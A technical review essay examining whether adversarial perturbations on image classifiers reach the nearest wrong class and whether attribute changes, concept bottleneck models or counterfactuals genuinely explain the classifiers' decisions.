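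Several features of the study limit how well it tests the founding claim. The researchers measured transfer, so they computed each perturbation from one network's gradient and read the class from another network. Gulshad and Smeulders used the same network for both steps, and in that setting the share of nearby classes could be higher or lower. The study's l∞ budget was 38/255, or about 0.15, larger than any in the founding experiments. Examples that failed to transfer are missing from the count, and images that transferred easily appear in it many times.

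The text also gives the number of examples in the top five as 215,717, which would be 74.6 percent of the total, but the table and the abstract both give 71 percent. The count is probably a misprint of 205,717, which differs by one digit and would be 71.1 percent.

Ozbulak and colleagues had a different reason for counting which classes the perturbed images ended up in. They wanted to know whether an attack should count as successful when it changes the prediction from one kind of brown dog to another, and argued that many such changes are plausible mistakes. Plausible mistakes are desirable when the perturbation is used for explanation.

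### Some classes are easier to reach than others

How easily a perturbation reaches a class depends on the network as well as the image. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tests perturbations that push many images towards one chosen class. On CIFAR-100, the perturbation for "bicycle" succeeded 95.3 percent of the time on a ResNet and 97.4 percent on a vision transformer. For "road", the rates were 14.6 and 93.1 percent. The paper's explanation is that the network recognises some classes by colours or other coarse features that a small perturbation can't easily imitate.

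These success rates are for perturbations shared between images, so they don't measure the distance from any one image to a class. Still, the gap for "road" is so large that two networks probably wouldn't agree on the nearest class for every photograph. A counter-class from ResNet-152 reflects how that network separates birds, and a vision transformer trained on the same photographs might produce a different counter-class.

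In *NatADiff* (2025), which makes images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), untargeted attacks outperformed targeted ones on every classifier tested except ViT-H, a large vision transformer. The paper infers that some targets are easier than others, and therefore argues for aiming at classes similar to the true one. The result agrees with the founding researchers' results for random targets, though the generated images change by much more than a few brightness steps per pixel. Neither set of results shows whether the untargeted attacks reached the nearest class.

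### What the attack ensembles of 2026 add

A minimum-norm attack deals with overshoot by continuing to search for a smaller perturbation after it has found one that works. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks into ensembles and tested them on 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. One attack, which they adapted from an existing fixed-budget method, estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient, shrinks its budget after every success and expands it after every failure. In the Cardinal example, an attack of this kind could first succeed at 0.06 in Scarlet Tanager, then shrink its budget and come back to Pine Grosbeak.

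Because every attack's result is only an upper bound on the true smallest distance, $\rho(x)$, the ensemble keeps the smallest size $d_a(x)$ that any attack $a$ finds:

$$\rho(x) \le \min_{a} d_a(x)$$

Adding attacks or computation can lower the estimate of the smallest successful perturbation but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues include runs that target the nine wrong classes with the highest confidence. If a run aimed at one of these classes ends in another wrong class, the result still counts, because they want to know how small a successful perturbation can be.

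They don't report a direct comparison of targeted and untargeted runs, but the way they divided their computation gives a clue. A selection algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the run, or the extension of a run, that improves the ensemble most per query, where a query is one pass forwards or backwards through the network. With a total of 4,000 queries per image, the algorithm selected no targeted runs under any norm. With 12,000, it divided the queries as shown in the table below, where the l0 norm counts the changed values and the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.

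| Norm | First untargeted runs | Untargeted runs from new starting points | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| l1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| l2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| l∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

The algorithm adds queries only where they improve the result, so under l0 and l2, targeted runs must have found smaller perturbations for some images than the runs already in the ensemble. Under l∞, the norm used in the original experiments, trying new starting points was nearly always a better use of computation than targeting a specific class.

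This mildly favours untargeted search under l∞, but it doesn't justify the 2020 procedure. The untargeted runs in the ensemble minimise the size of the perturbation and start from several different points, while IFGSM with a fixed budget does neither. The l∞ attacks also came close to their best possible score with only 4,000 queries, so targeted runs had little left to improve. And the comparison covers only the size of the perturbations. Two runs can find perturbations of almost equal size that move the image into different classes, which hardly matters for measuring robustness but changes the explanation.

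### Checking nearness for one image

Someone who wants to know whether an untargeted perturbation found the nearest class can search towards each plausible class and compare the results:

1. Fix the norm and the range of valid pixel values, and record the network's logits for the clean image.
2. Make a list of candidate classes. It should include the classes with the highest logits, those with the smallest estimated distances by DeepFool's ratio, and those that a person would find similar.
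3. Run a targeted attack at each candidate and look for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Record the class the image actually reaches, because it may not be the target.
4. Repeat the search from several starting points and with a second attack. Keep the smallest successful perturbation for each class.
5. Compare these sizes, and check whether the class with the smallest is the one that the untargeted run reached.

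In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiment, a candidate list of the four highest-ranked wrong classes would have missed 29 percent of the destinations. Scionis and colleagues use nine. One can also choose candidates by similarity in meaning, using a language model to compare class names. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) does this with BERT, TinyLLAMA and CLIP, and finds that they are better for choosing targets than WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's hierarchy, particularly when the aim is a distant class. The list should also include the untargeted run's destination and every class it passed through.

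The Cardinal example shows why step 3 needs a search over budgets. With a budget of 0.12, a run targeted at Pine Grosbeak settles at a change of about 0.035, where the probability of Pine Grosbeak is highest. It doesn't overshoot into Scarlet Tanager because the loss rises again once the probability of Scarlet Tanager starts to increase. But 0.035 is still well above the 0.02 needed to cross the boundary. A budget of half of 0.035 fails, and repeatedly halving the interval between the largest failure and the smallest success narrows the answer to between 0.0197 and 0.0219 after four runs. The same search for Scarlet Tanager ends near 0.05.

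With sizes of 0.02 and 0.05, the conclusion is fairly safe. Both figures are upper bounds, so a better attack might lower the 0.05, but it would have to lower it by more than half to change the order. If the sizes were 0.020 and 0.021, and different starting points moved each by 0.002, it would be sensible to report a tie between the two counter-classes. Attacks can't prove that Pine Grosbeak is the nearest class, because they can't rule out a smaller perturbation that leads to another class, including one left off the list.

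With ten candidates, eight budgets each and 20 steps per run, the search takes 1,600 gradient computations per photograph, or 8,000 with five starting points, compared with 20 for a single untargeted run. But it doesn't have to be run on every photograph. A random sample of 400 test photographs that the untargeted attack moved to a wrong class would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often that class is also the nearest one the search can find.

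## Do the changed attributes reveal the chosen class or only restate it?

Gulshad and Smeulders conclude that the changed attributes indicate which class the perturbation reached. The general classifier already outputs that class, so the conclusion matters as a check on the explanation. If the changed attributes fit another species better than the one the classifier chose, they can hardly be the reason for its choice.

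However, two classifiers classify every perturbed photograph, and for one of them the conclusion is true by construction. The attribute-based classifier predicts attribute values and picks the class with the nearest attribute vector. Whenever it labels a Cardinal as a Pine Grosbeak, the predicted attributes must therefore be closer to Pine Grosbeak's vector than to any other, even if the model's weights are random. Only the general classifier, which picks a class without computing any attributes, can test the conclusion.

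### Whose mistakes did the experiments count?

In October 2019, Gulshad and colleagues based the conclusion partly on the attribute-based classifier's drop in accuracy, which contains no information about the general classifier's answers.

The papers' comparison of distances may avoid this circularity. It uses photographs that were classified correctly when clean and "misclassified with a standard network" when perturbed. "Standard network" means the ordinary ResNet-152 rather than the adversarially trained one. Both classifiers use features from the ordinary network, so the phrase doesn't settle which of them made the mistake. The notation suggests it was the general classifier, because the papers introduce the symbol for the wrong class as that classifier's output. If so, the test isn't circular, but it still ignores the direction of the change.

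The rules for choosing which attributes to display are also circular. The rule for the clean photograph uses the counter-class vector, so someone must know the counter-class before applying it. In the Cardinal example, the rule picks "crested head" when the counter-class is Pine Grosbeak. If the counter-class is instead an invented species with a crest and a black beak, the rule picks "red beak", although the photograph and the predictions are the same. A reader could infer from "red beak" that the counter-class has a crest, but only because the experimenter had already put that class into the formula.

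The rule for the perturbed photograph uses the true class's vector instead, so the chosen class's attributes aren't built into it. But it returns an attribute even when the perturbation has done nothing. For the clean Cardinal prediction, it gives differences of −0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 and picks "black beak", the same attribute it picks after the perturbation. Showing that the perturbation produced a list of attributes therefore requires running the same rule on the clean photograph and comparing the results.

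### How often the classifiers disagreed on birds

The published accuracies are enough to set limits on how well the attributes could match the general classifier's choice. At a budget of 0.01, the general classifier was right for 31 percent of the bird photographs and the attribute-based classifier for about 57 percent. Even if the second was right for every photograph that the first got right, a remainder is left over:

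$$P(\text{attributes right, general wrong}) \;\ge\; 0.57 - 0.31 = 0.26$$

That is about 1,500 of the 5,794 photographs.

The perturbation didn't cause all of these disagreements. The general classifier was already wrong for 19 percent of the clean photographs, so those errors could account for up to 19 of the 26 points. For at least 7 percent of the photographs, or about 400, the perturbation changed the prediction to a wrong species while the attributes still matched the right one. The 57 percent is approximate, so the 7 could be off by a point or two.

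Seven is probably far too low, because it holds only if the attributes were right for every photograph that the general classifier got wrong before the attack. Both classifiers use the same features, so their mistakes probably overlap. Suppose the attributes were right for 5 of those 19 points, and for 28 of the 31 points that the general classifier still got right after the attack. The remaining 24 points would then come from the 50 or so that the perturbation moved, so the attributes would still match the original species for nearly half of the moved photographs.

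The same figures limit how often the attributes can have matched the counter-class. The attributes fitted a wrong species best for about 43 percent of the photographs, while the general classifier was wrong for 69 percent. The attributes can therefore have matched the general classifier's choice in at most 62 percent of its mistakes, or 86 percent counting only the photographs that the perturbation moved. The actual rates could be anywhere below these limits.

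On the two coarse-grained datasets, the two accuracies fell together, so subtracting one from the other gives a minimum disagreement of only about 3 points. That small difference doesn't show that the classifiers agreed, since they could have chosen different wrong classes for the same image.

A defender of the method could fairly reply that its claim is about which attributes changed, not which class's vector is nearest. Suppose the perturbation moved the Cardinal's attributes only half as far as before, to 0.65 for crested head, 0.55 for red beak, 0.35 for plain head and 0.45 for black beak. The prediction would still be closest to Cardinal's vector, at a distance of 0.81 compared with 1.20 for Pine Grosbeak. But every change would be towards Pine Grosbeak, and a reader who saw only the changes could guess that class. The disagreement on birds shows that the predicted attributes often fail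 to match the chosen class. It doesn't show whether the direction of change matches that class, which nobody has measured across a whole dataset.

### One cause with two effects

Even if the attribute changes always pointed to the right species, they might not explain the decision. The class scores and the attributes depend on the same features, so the perturbation changes both, and neither change causes the other. Gulshad and Smeulders nonetheless say their explanations give "a causal reason", and a sentence such as "with a plain head and a black beak it would be a Pine Grosbeak" sounds causal.

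If we overwrote the predicted value for "crested head" with 0, the general classifier would still predict "Cardinal", because it doesn't use the attribute values.

The attributes can also give the wrong reason for the change in class. Suppose Pine Grosbeaks usually appear on snowy branches in the training photographs, and the general classifier chooses that species whenever its "snow" feature exceeds 0.5. The attribute model computes "red beak" from a separate colour feature. A perturbation that raises the snow feature from 0.2 to 0.7 also lowers the colour feature from 0.8 to 0.3, because both depend on the same pixels. The class changes and "red beak" falls, so the explanation attributes the change to the beak. But the network would still predict "Pine Grosbeak" if the colour feature were restored to 0.8.

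The sizes of the two models leave plenty of room for this. With 2,048 features and only 312 attributes, the features can change in at least 1,736 independent directions without altering a single attribute. Whether the perturbation makes much use of those directions is a question that one could answer from the original experiment. Write $d$ for the change in features and $W$ for the attribute model's weights, and split $d$ into two parts:

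$$d = d_{\text{seen}} + d_{\text{unseen}}, \qquad d_{\text{unseen}}^\top W = 0$$

The unseen part of the feature change does not affect the attributes. Adding only this part to the clean features and computing the class scores would show whether the decision changes while the attributes stay the same. If the decision usually changes, the attribute changes are a side effect. If it changes only when the seen part is added, the attribute model at least depends on the same features as the decision. This test needs no new training or images.

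### Models that compute the class from the attributes

Another way to meet the objection is to change the model. A concept bottleneck model computes the class from its predicted concepts alone. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) write such a model as three functions applied in sequence: an encoder $f$ from the image to features, a layer $g$ from features to concepts, and a layer $h$ from concepts to class scores. The class scores are $h(g(f(x)))$, so a perturbation can change the class only by changing the concepts. A user can also overwrite a concept and see whether the class changes.

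When $h$ is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. Write $w_{c,i}$ for the weight that class $c$ gives to concept $i$. The counter-class $c$ gains on the original class $y$ by:

$$\Delta(Z_c - Z_y) = \sum_i (w_{c,i} - w_{y,i})\,\Delta A_i$$

In the Cardinal example, each of the four attributes changes by 0.5 in Pine Grosbeak's favour. Suppose the weight differences between Pine Grosbeak and Cardinal are −2 for crested head, −0.5 for red beak, 1 for plain head and 0.5 for black beak. Pine Grosbeak then gains 2 points on Cardinal: 1 from the crest, 0.5 from the plain head and 0.25 from each beak attribute. The crest accounts for half of this gain in the bottleneck model, but ranking the attributes by how much they changed would put all four in a tie.

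In a bottleneck model, the attributes restate the decision usefully because they determine it. But the explanation applies only to that model and can't establish anything for certain about an ordinary ResNet-152. The attribute-based classifier of 2019 already had this structure, but Gulshad and her colleagues used its attributes to explain the general classifier's decision, which didn't depend on them.

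#### Neural probabilistic circuits

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a version of the bottleneck in which the link between attributes and class is a set of probabilities. One network estimates the probability of each attribute value, such as "red" for colour. A second component, the probabilistic circuit, gives the probability of each class for every combination of values. The model multiplies the two and adds up the results over all combinations $a$:

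$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} \left(\prod_{k} P(a_k \mid x)\right) P(y \mid a)$$

Suppose a model classifies birds by two attributes, the head and the beak. A crest with a red beak always means Cardinal, a plain head with a black beak always means Pine Grosbeak, and the mixed combinations are equally likely to be either species. If the model gives a clean photograph a probability of 0.9 for a crest and 0.8 for a red beak, Cardinal gets 0.72 from a crest with a red beak and 0.13 from the mixed combinations, or 0.85 in total. If a perturbation lowers the two attribute probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, Cardinal falls to 0.35 and the prediction changes to Pine Grosbeak, with a probability of 0.65.

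Chen and Zhao assume that the attributes are independent of one another given the image. They prove that, on average over images, the largest change an attacker can cause in the class probabilities is no greater than the sum of the largest changes in the separate attributes. In the example, the class probability changes by 0.5 and the attribute probabilities change by 0.5 each, which sum to 1. A large change of class in this model therefore comes with a change in the attributes, which the 2020 method does not guarantee.

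The limit doesn't make the model hard to fool, since an attacker can still change the attributes. Chen and Zhao tested this on images of five handwritten digits in a row, where each digit is an attribute and the class is the sum of the digits. The model was 99.40 percent accurate on clean images, but attacks meant to make it misread one digit, with an l∞ budget of 0.11, reduced accuracy to below 40 percent.

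They then changed how the model combines its two parts, without retraining either, and kept accuracy above 80 percent under the same attack. The change works like an error-correcting code. Chen and Zhao had restricted the digit combinations so that any two classes differed in at least five digits. The modified model credits a class with its own combinations and with all those that differ from them in up to $r$ digits:

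$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d_{\min} - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest number of attributes by which two classes differ. With $d_{\min} = 5$, the model tolerates two misread attributes. This would help little with birds, because a single pair of species that differs in only one or two attributes reduces $r$, the number of errors the model tolerates, to 0. The tolerance also weakens the link between attributes and class that makes a bottleneck model explanatory, because an attribute can change completely without affecting the class.

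Chen and Zhao's experiment on traffic signs suggests that a list of changed attributes can mislead. An attack on one attribute also made the model much worse at recognising the others. They suspect that the model had learned attributes together. In their data, for example, diamond-shaped signs are always white, so the model may use the shape to judge the colour. Training on attacked images reduced the effect. Similarly, when explaining how a bird was classified, the score for "black beak" could rise only because the model has learned that black beaks usually accompany plain heads.

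#### Robustness results from 2026

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* tests a bottleneck model with 312 concepts on 15 bird species. Because the model's last layer is linear, the paper can calculate the smallest change in concept values that gives two classes equal scores. It uses the distance formula from the four-class example, with concepts in place of pixels. Unlike the 2020 method, this finds the nearest counter-class, measured in attributes, without an attack.

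The main robustness result, the jump from 0.46 to over 4,200, is less convincing. The summary pairs it with a loss of accuracy of only 2.2 percent, but the two figures come from different versions of the model:

| Strength of the added training term | Accuracy (%) | Reported size of the smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,249.58 |

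The version with the huge figure lost more than 10 points. The figure can't be an ordinary distance between possible concept values. Each of the 312 concepts lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values are more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing one photograph's concepts with those of a photograph predicted to be another class changes the answer and stays within that distance. The table labels the measure "relative" but doesn't define what it is relative to. One possible cause is the paper's formula for attacks involving many classes, which requires the target class to beat every other class by exactly the same margin. This is much stricter than requiring the target to have the highest score, and it can require a far larger change.

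Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on whether changed concepts go with a changed class. The generator that made their bird images also lists 15 concepts for each image. They counted how many flipped under perturbation, and separately measured how far the bottleneck model's own concept values moved. The number of flips was a poor guide to whether the model would change its answer, while the movement of its concept values tracked the changes more consistently. A long list of changed attributes therefore doesn't imply a changed decision, which depends on how much the attributes that the model relies on have moved.

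Zhang and colleagues also attacked the models directly through the generator. The bottleneck model withstood attacks on the generator's input better than the ordinary classifier, but withstood attacks on the concepts less well. A larger concept vocabulary didn't reliably help. In the test on ten broad classes that flipped the most concepts, the bottleneck model changed 9.29 percent of its answers with a 27-concept vocabulary, compared with 9.42 percent for the ordinary classifier. With 36 concepts, the bottleneck model changed 3.11 percent and the ordinary classifier 2.65 percent. These differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results on generated images don't replace tests with pixel-level attacks.

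An attacker can also manipulate the human-readable part of a model, including its attribute predictions. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people trust models with such a part too readily.

### Asking a separate model

The attribute model of 2019 and 2020 used the attacked network's own features. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built ConceptLens, which instead uses a separate model trained on 14.1 million images to match images with text. ConceptLens measures how well an image matches a phrase, how strongly the image supports each word, and which part of the image goes with each word. The researchers call the change in these measurements after an attack a concept shift.

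In one case study, Chang and colleagues took photographs of airplanes that a perturbation of 16/255 had moved to the class "bird". The support for the word "airplane" shifted slightly, while "body" and "sky" shifted more. The researchers infer that the attacked classifier relies heavily on those two concepts. But the common-cause objection applies here too. The perturbation changed the output of both models, and a shift in the separate model's output doesn't show what the attacked classifier used. Supporting the inference would require altering only the sky and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

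ConceptLens also detects attacked images by comparing their measurements with those of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it detected all images altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method with budgets of 8/255 or more. It detected only 66 percent of images from a Carlini and Wagner attack and 52.5 percent from DeepFool, both of which look for small perturbations. Chang and colleagues conclude that a small perturbation can fool a classifier while barely changing the meaning of the image. Perturbation size doesn't fully explain the detection rates, since the tool detected 95 percent of images altered with a budget of only 2/255 in a different task, matching photographs with captions.

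These detection rates don't show that a reader could identify the wrong class from the concepts. For the CIFAR-10 images, the tool received the phrase "this is an image of" followed by the label the attack had produced. The wrong class was therefore one of its inputs, much as it was for the 2020 rule for clean photographs.

### A test that could settle the question

A fair test would hide the general classifier's answer and try to predict it from the attribute changes alone. The bird collection is suitable because it has attribute labels for individual photographs as well as for species. The test could run as follows:

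1. Train an attribute model on the photograph labels, using a network that shares no weights with the general classifier.
2. Perturb each test photograph against the general classifier, and keep those that it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Record the wrong species, but keep it out of the next step.
3. Compute the change in predicted attributes, $\Delta A = A(\hat{x}) - A(x)$. Score each of the 199 wrong species by how well this change points from the true species $y$ towards it, and choose the highest:

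$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{k \neq y} \frac{\Delta A \cdot (\varphi(k) - \varphi(y))}{\|\varphi(k) - \varphi(y)\|_2}$$

4. Count how often $\hat{c}$ is the species that the general classifier chose.

In the four-attribute example, suppose Scarlet Tanager has a plain head but neither a red nor a black beak. With the original changes of 0.5 in each attribute, Pine Grosbeak scores 1.00 and Scarlet Tanager 0.87. If "black beak" rose by only 0.1, Pine Grosbeak would drop to 0.80 and Scarlet Tanager would score higher. A single attribute can decide between two similar species, so the test would also show how precise the attribute predictions need to be.

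Guessing would be right only about 0.5 percent of the time, so a better baseline is the runner-up species on the clean photograph. Ozbulak and colleagues' results on ImageNet suggest that this baseline could be strong, since perturbed images were often assigned to classes that a network had already ranked near the top. If the runner-up were right for 45 percent of the photographs and the attribute changes for 40 percent, the attributes would contain information about the decision, but less than the network's scores on the clean image. The next step would be to test whether combining the two predicts the decision better than the runner-up alone. The most informative photographs are those that ended up in a species other than the runner-up, because the baseline is always wrong for them.

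A control for the scoring rule is also necessary. Adding random noise within the same budget to each photograph would show which species the rule favours when the change isn't aimed at any class. In the original experiment, about 2,900 bird photographs changed class at a budget of 0.01, enough to estimate each success rate to within about two percentage points. The test should also include larger budgets, because the separate attribute model may hardly react to the smallest perturbations.

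Running the original attribute model on the same photographs would help interpret the result. If its attribute changes identified the species but the separate model's did not, the attributes would be putting the attacked network's features into words, and there would be no sign that another network would find the same attributes in the image. If both models' changes identified the species, the perturbation would have altered something that two separately trained networks associate with the counter-class. If neither model's changes beat the runner-up, a reader would learn more about the counter-class from the clean photograph's second-highest score than from the changed attributes.

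## Can the perturbed image itself serve as an explanation?

A counterfactual explanation is commonly described as an input close to the original for which the model gives a different answer, and the perturbed image fits that description. For a loan application, such an input can show the applicant that €5,000 more in salary would have secured the loan. But a person looking at the perturbed photograph learns almost nothing, because up to 150,528 pixel values have changed only slightly. The perturbed Cardinal still looks like a Cardinal, which is why Gulshad and Smeulders translate the perturbation into attributes.

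### One calculation in two fields

Explanations and attacks can come from the same calculation, which Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes as:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{des})$$

The first term keeps the new input $x'$ close to the original $x$. The second pulls the model's output $f(x')$ towards the desired answer, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner's objective has the same form. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017 and described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

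Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far the methods coincide. They assume that the model's score is linear near the input, with weights $w$, and that the explanation aims for a target score $s$. Their formula for the change that Wachter's method makes, with the l2 norm as the distance, simplifies to:

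$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Here λ multiplies the distance, so a larger λ gives a smaller change. When the target is the decision boundary ($s = 0$), the step is the same as DeepFool's except for the λ in the denominator. In the four-class example, C's logit starts 2 below A's and the weight difference is (−4, 0). DeepFool lowers the first number by 0.5. Wachter's method lowers it by 0.4 when λ is 4, by 0.47 when λ is 1, and by almost 0.5 when λ is close to zero.

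Pawelczyk and colleagues give a positive value of λ, $\|w\|_2^2/(\|w\|_2^2 - 1)$, at which the two methods should match exactly. In this example, that λ is 1.07, which lowers the number by only 0.47 and leaves the image in A. The methods match exactly only as λ goes to zero. This doesn't affect their main point, since both methods move the input in the same direction and differ only in how far.

They also compared the methods on personal records, including income data and data on defendants awaiting a bail decision. For each record, they ranked the inputs by how an attack changed them and by how a counterfactual method changed them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means identical rankings. These are the averages for neural networks:

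| Attack | Wachter's method, bail | Wachter's method, income | Generator-based counterfactuals, bail | Generator-based counterfactuals, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Generator-based attack | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The generator-based methods search the latent space of a generative model trained to produce realistic records, rather than changing the inputs directly. The correlations are highest when the attack and the explanation search the same space. Whether a method's search must stay among realistic inputs is therefore a better guide to its output than the method's purpose.

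Each of these records contains only a handful of inputs, so we can't infer from them how the rankings would compare over 150,528 pixel values. The bounds that Pawelczyk and colleagues prove also depend on the linear approximation. For images, their result mainly gives us reason to expect that an unconstrained search for a counterfactual will return an adversarial example.

### What separates a counterfactual from an adversarial example?

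Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in what their inputs mean. A salary means something to an applicant, whereas the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a birdwatcher. They conclude that explaining deep networks requires interpreting the hidden layers. The attribute-based classifier attempts this by converting hidden features into named properties.

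Freiesleben objects that meaningful inputs don't rule out attacks. His example is an applicant who obtains a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is an understandable feature, but the false entry still fools the model. He argues that an input is adversarial because the model misclassifies it, and supports this by imagining a classifier that is always right. One can still search for the nearest image that this classifier labels differently. For a handwritten 3, that might be a 9 that resembles it. The 9 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier has labeled it correctly.

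His definitions also require a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different class, whereas an adversarial example can be any misclassified input within a chosen distance ε. Closeness matters for an explanation because a larger change may include parts that did not affect the class. Suppose the nearest approved version of a rejected loan application has a higher salary, and a slightly more distant one has the same higher salary and a different gender. An applicant who sees only the second could conclude that gender affected the decision.

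The same objection applies to untargeted IFGSM. At every step, it changes each pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so a patch of sky that hardly affects the decision changes as much as the beak. Freiesleben warns that explanations have less explanatory power when they come from gradient steps that don't guarantee minimal distance.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, explicitly depart from Freiesleben by using the size of the change to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. They search for counterfactuals while training a network. From each search, they keep the most altered version in which every input has changed by less than ε, and treat it as an adversarial example. They count a version as a finished counterfactual if it reaches a set probability for the target class. The size rule is convenient for training because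 a program can measure the change without asking a person for the correct label.

Altmeyer and colleagues treat plausibility as a separate quality. A counterfactual is plausible if it is likely to occur among real inputs of the target class. The perturbed Cardinal fails this test badly. If the original image's pixel values differ from those of real Pine Grosbeak photographs by 0.25 on average, a perturbation with a budget of 0.01 can reduce that difference to 0.24 at best.

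The criteria give different results for some birds. In the table, ε is 0.1 and the decision boundary between Cardinal and Pine Grosbeak lies at a change of 0.02, as in the earlier example of overshoot.

| Image | Closest image with another class? | Adversarial by misclassification? | Adversarial by size? | Plausible in its new class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal changed by 0.02, classified as Pine Grosbeak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
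| Cardinal changed by 0.06, classified as Scarlet Tanager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pine Grosbeak that the network first took for a Cardinal, changed by 0.02 and now classified correctly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redrawn bird with a plain head and black beak, classified as Pine Grosbeak | No | No | No | Yes |

The perturbation corrected the network's initial wrong answer for the Pine Grosbeak, so the perturbed image is not misclassified. It is also plausible, since the photograph shows a real Pine Grosbeak. But the perturbation is the same sort of invisible noise as the Cardinal's, so a person comparing the original and perturbed images would still have no idea why the network changed its answer.

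To serve as an explanation, a plausible image also has to differ visibly from the original, and the visible difference has to be what changed the classifier's decision. The nearest image that Freiesleben's perfect classifier calls a Pine Grosbeak would show a Pine Grosbeak, so a search for the smallest change can produce a visible one if the classifier is good enough.

### Robust networks and human observers

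Adversarial training brings a network somewhat closer to that ideal. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found recognisable features of the target class in perturbations against robust networks.

A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose Pine Grosbeaks have black beaks, whose pixel values differ from those of red beaks by 0.5, and their photographs also contain a faint pixel pattern with an amplitude of 0.01. An ordinary network can learn from both. If a network instead trains on images perturbed with a budget of 0.03, the perturbation can erase or reverse the faint pattern in every photograph, but it can remove only 6 percent of the difference in beak colour. The pattern no longer predicts the species, so the network has to rely on the beak. Its gradient then points to the beak, as does any perturbation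 computed from it.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) provides the best evidence that people can see the effect of a perturbation. Small perturbations from standard networks barely changed people's judgements of what an image showed. Similarly small perturbations from robust networks strongly disrupted those judgements, and people were almost as sensitive to them as the networks were. These perturbations could also steer people towards a category the researchers had chosen in advance. This is close to what a visual explanation needs, because the person and the network both respond to the change.

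It also complicates Freiesleben's criterion. If people see a Pine Grosbeak in the perturbed Cardinal, the network is no longer clearly wrong to call it one, because the true label comes from human judgement and the perturbation has changed that judgement. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls for precision about what would count as an adversarial example for human vision. Human responses vary from one trial to the next, depend on what the person saw before and provide no gradient, so nobody can run the usual attacks on a person.

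A perturbation can influence what people see without helping them understand the classifier. To test whether it helps, researchers could show people the original and perturbed photographs and ask them to predict how the network classifies new ones.

Altmeyer and colleagues measured plausibility without human observers. They trained small networks on counterfactuals and compared them with ordinarily trained ones on nine datasets, most of them tabular or synthetic. On MNIST, the only image dataset, training on counterfactuals reduced the average distance between the counterfactuals and real digits of the target class by about 6 percent. A second measure, which compares whole collections of images, showed no reliable difference. In their published examples, they judge the digits recognisable after training on counterfactuals but not after ordinary training.

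On MNIST, with the top and bottom five rows of pixels held fixed, the counterfactuals required changes about 35 percent larger than on the ordinary network. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the small adversarial changes available on the ordinary network. A search for the smallest change will select such a change if one exists, so a visible explanation tends to require a larger perturbation than an invisible one.

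Another drawback of using a robust network for explanation is that a recognisable perturbation shows what the robust network responds to, which may differ from what the ordinary ResNet-152 responds to. Replacing the ordinary network with the robust one would solve this, but Gulshad and colleagues reported that the robust network was less accurate on clean photographs.

### Averaging perturbations over many networks

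Perturbations from ordinary networks may already contain recognisable features hidden by noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this by averaging perturbations of the same photograph computed on 270 networks. They reasoned that each network learns only some of an object's features, and that its gradient also contains noise unrelated to the other networks' noise. Averaging combines the partial features while the noise largely cancels. If the noise is independent, averaging over 270 networks reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{270}$, or about 16.

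One experiment used 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and made ten copies of each with a little random noise added, which brought the number of perturbations in each average to 2,700. The averages showed outlines of the objects, such as the contour of a shark in the perturbation of a shark photograph.

Menn and colleagues then showed the averaged perturbations, without the photographs, to four groups of twelve people. Each group classified 50 perturbations made with IFGSM, choosing among the 20 classes. People named the class of the original photograph 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. The researchers didn't run this test on perturbations from a single network, but they tested both kinds on a separate network, VGG-16, which identified 56 percent of the averaged perturbations and 5.5 percent of those from one network.

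The averaged perturbations were also better attacks. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, perturbations from a single network lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8 to 63.3 percent, while averaged ones lowered it to 13.2 percent. Most of the effect came from the object. Perturbing only the area inside its outline left the networks 32 to 37 percent accurate, depending on the attack, while perturbing only the background left them 61 to 69 percent accurate. This is evidence that the visible outlines help cause the errors.

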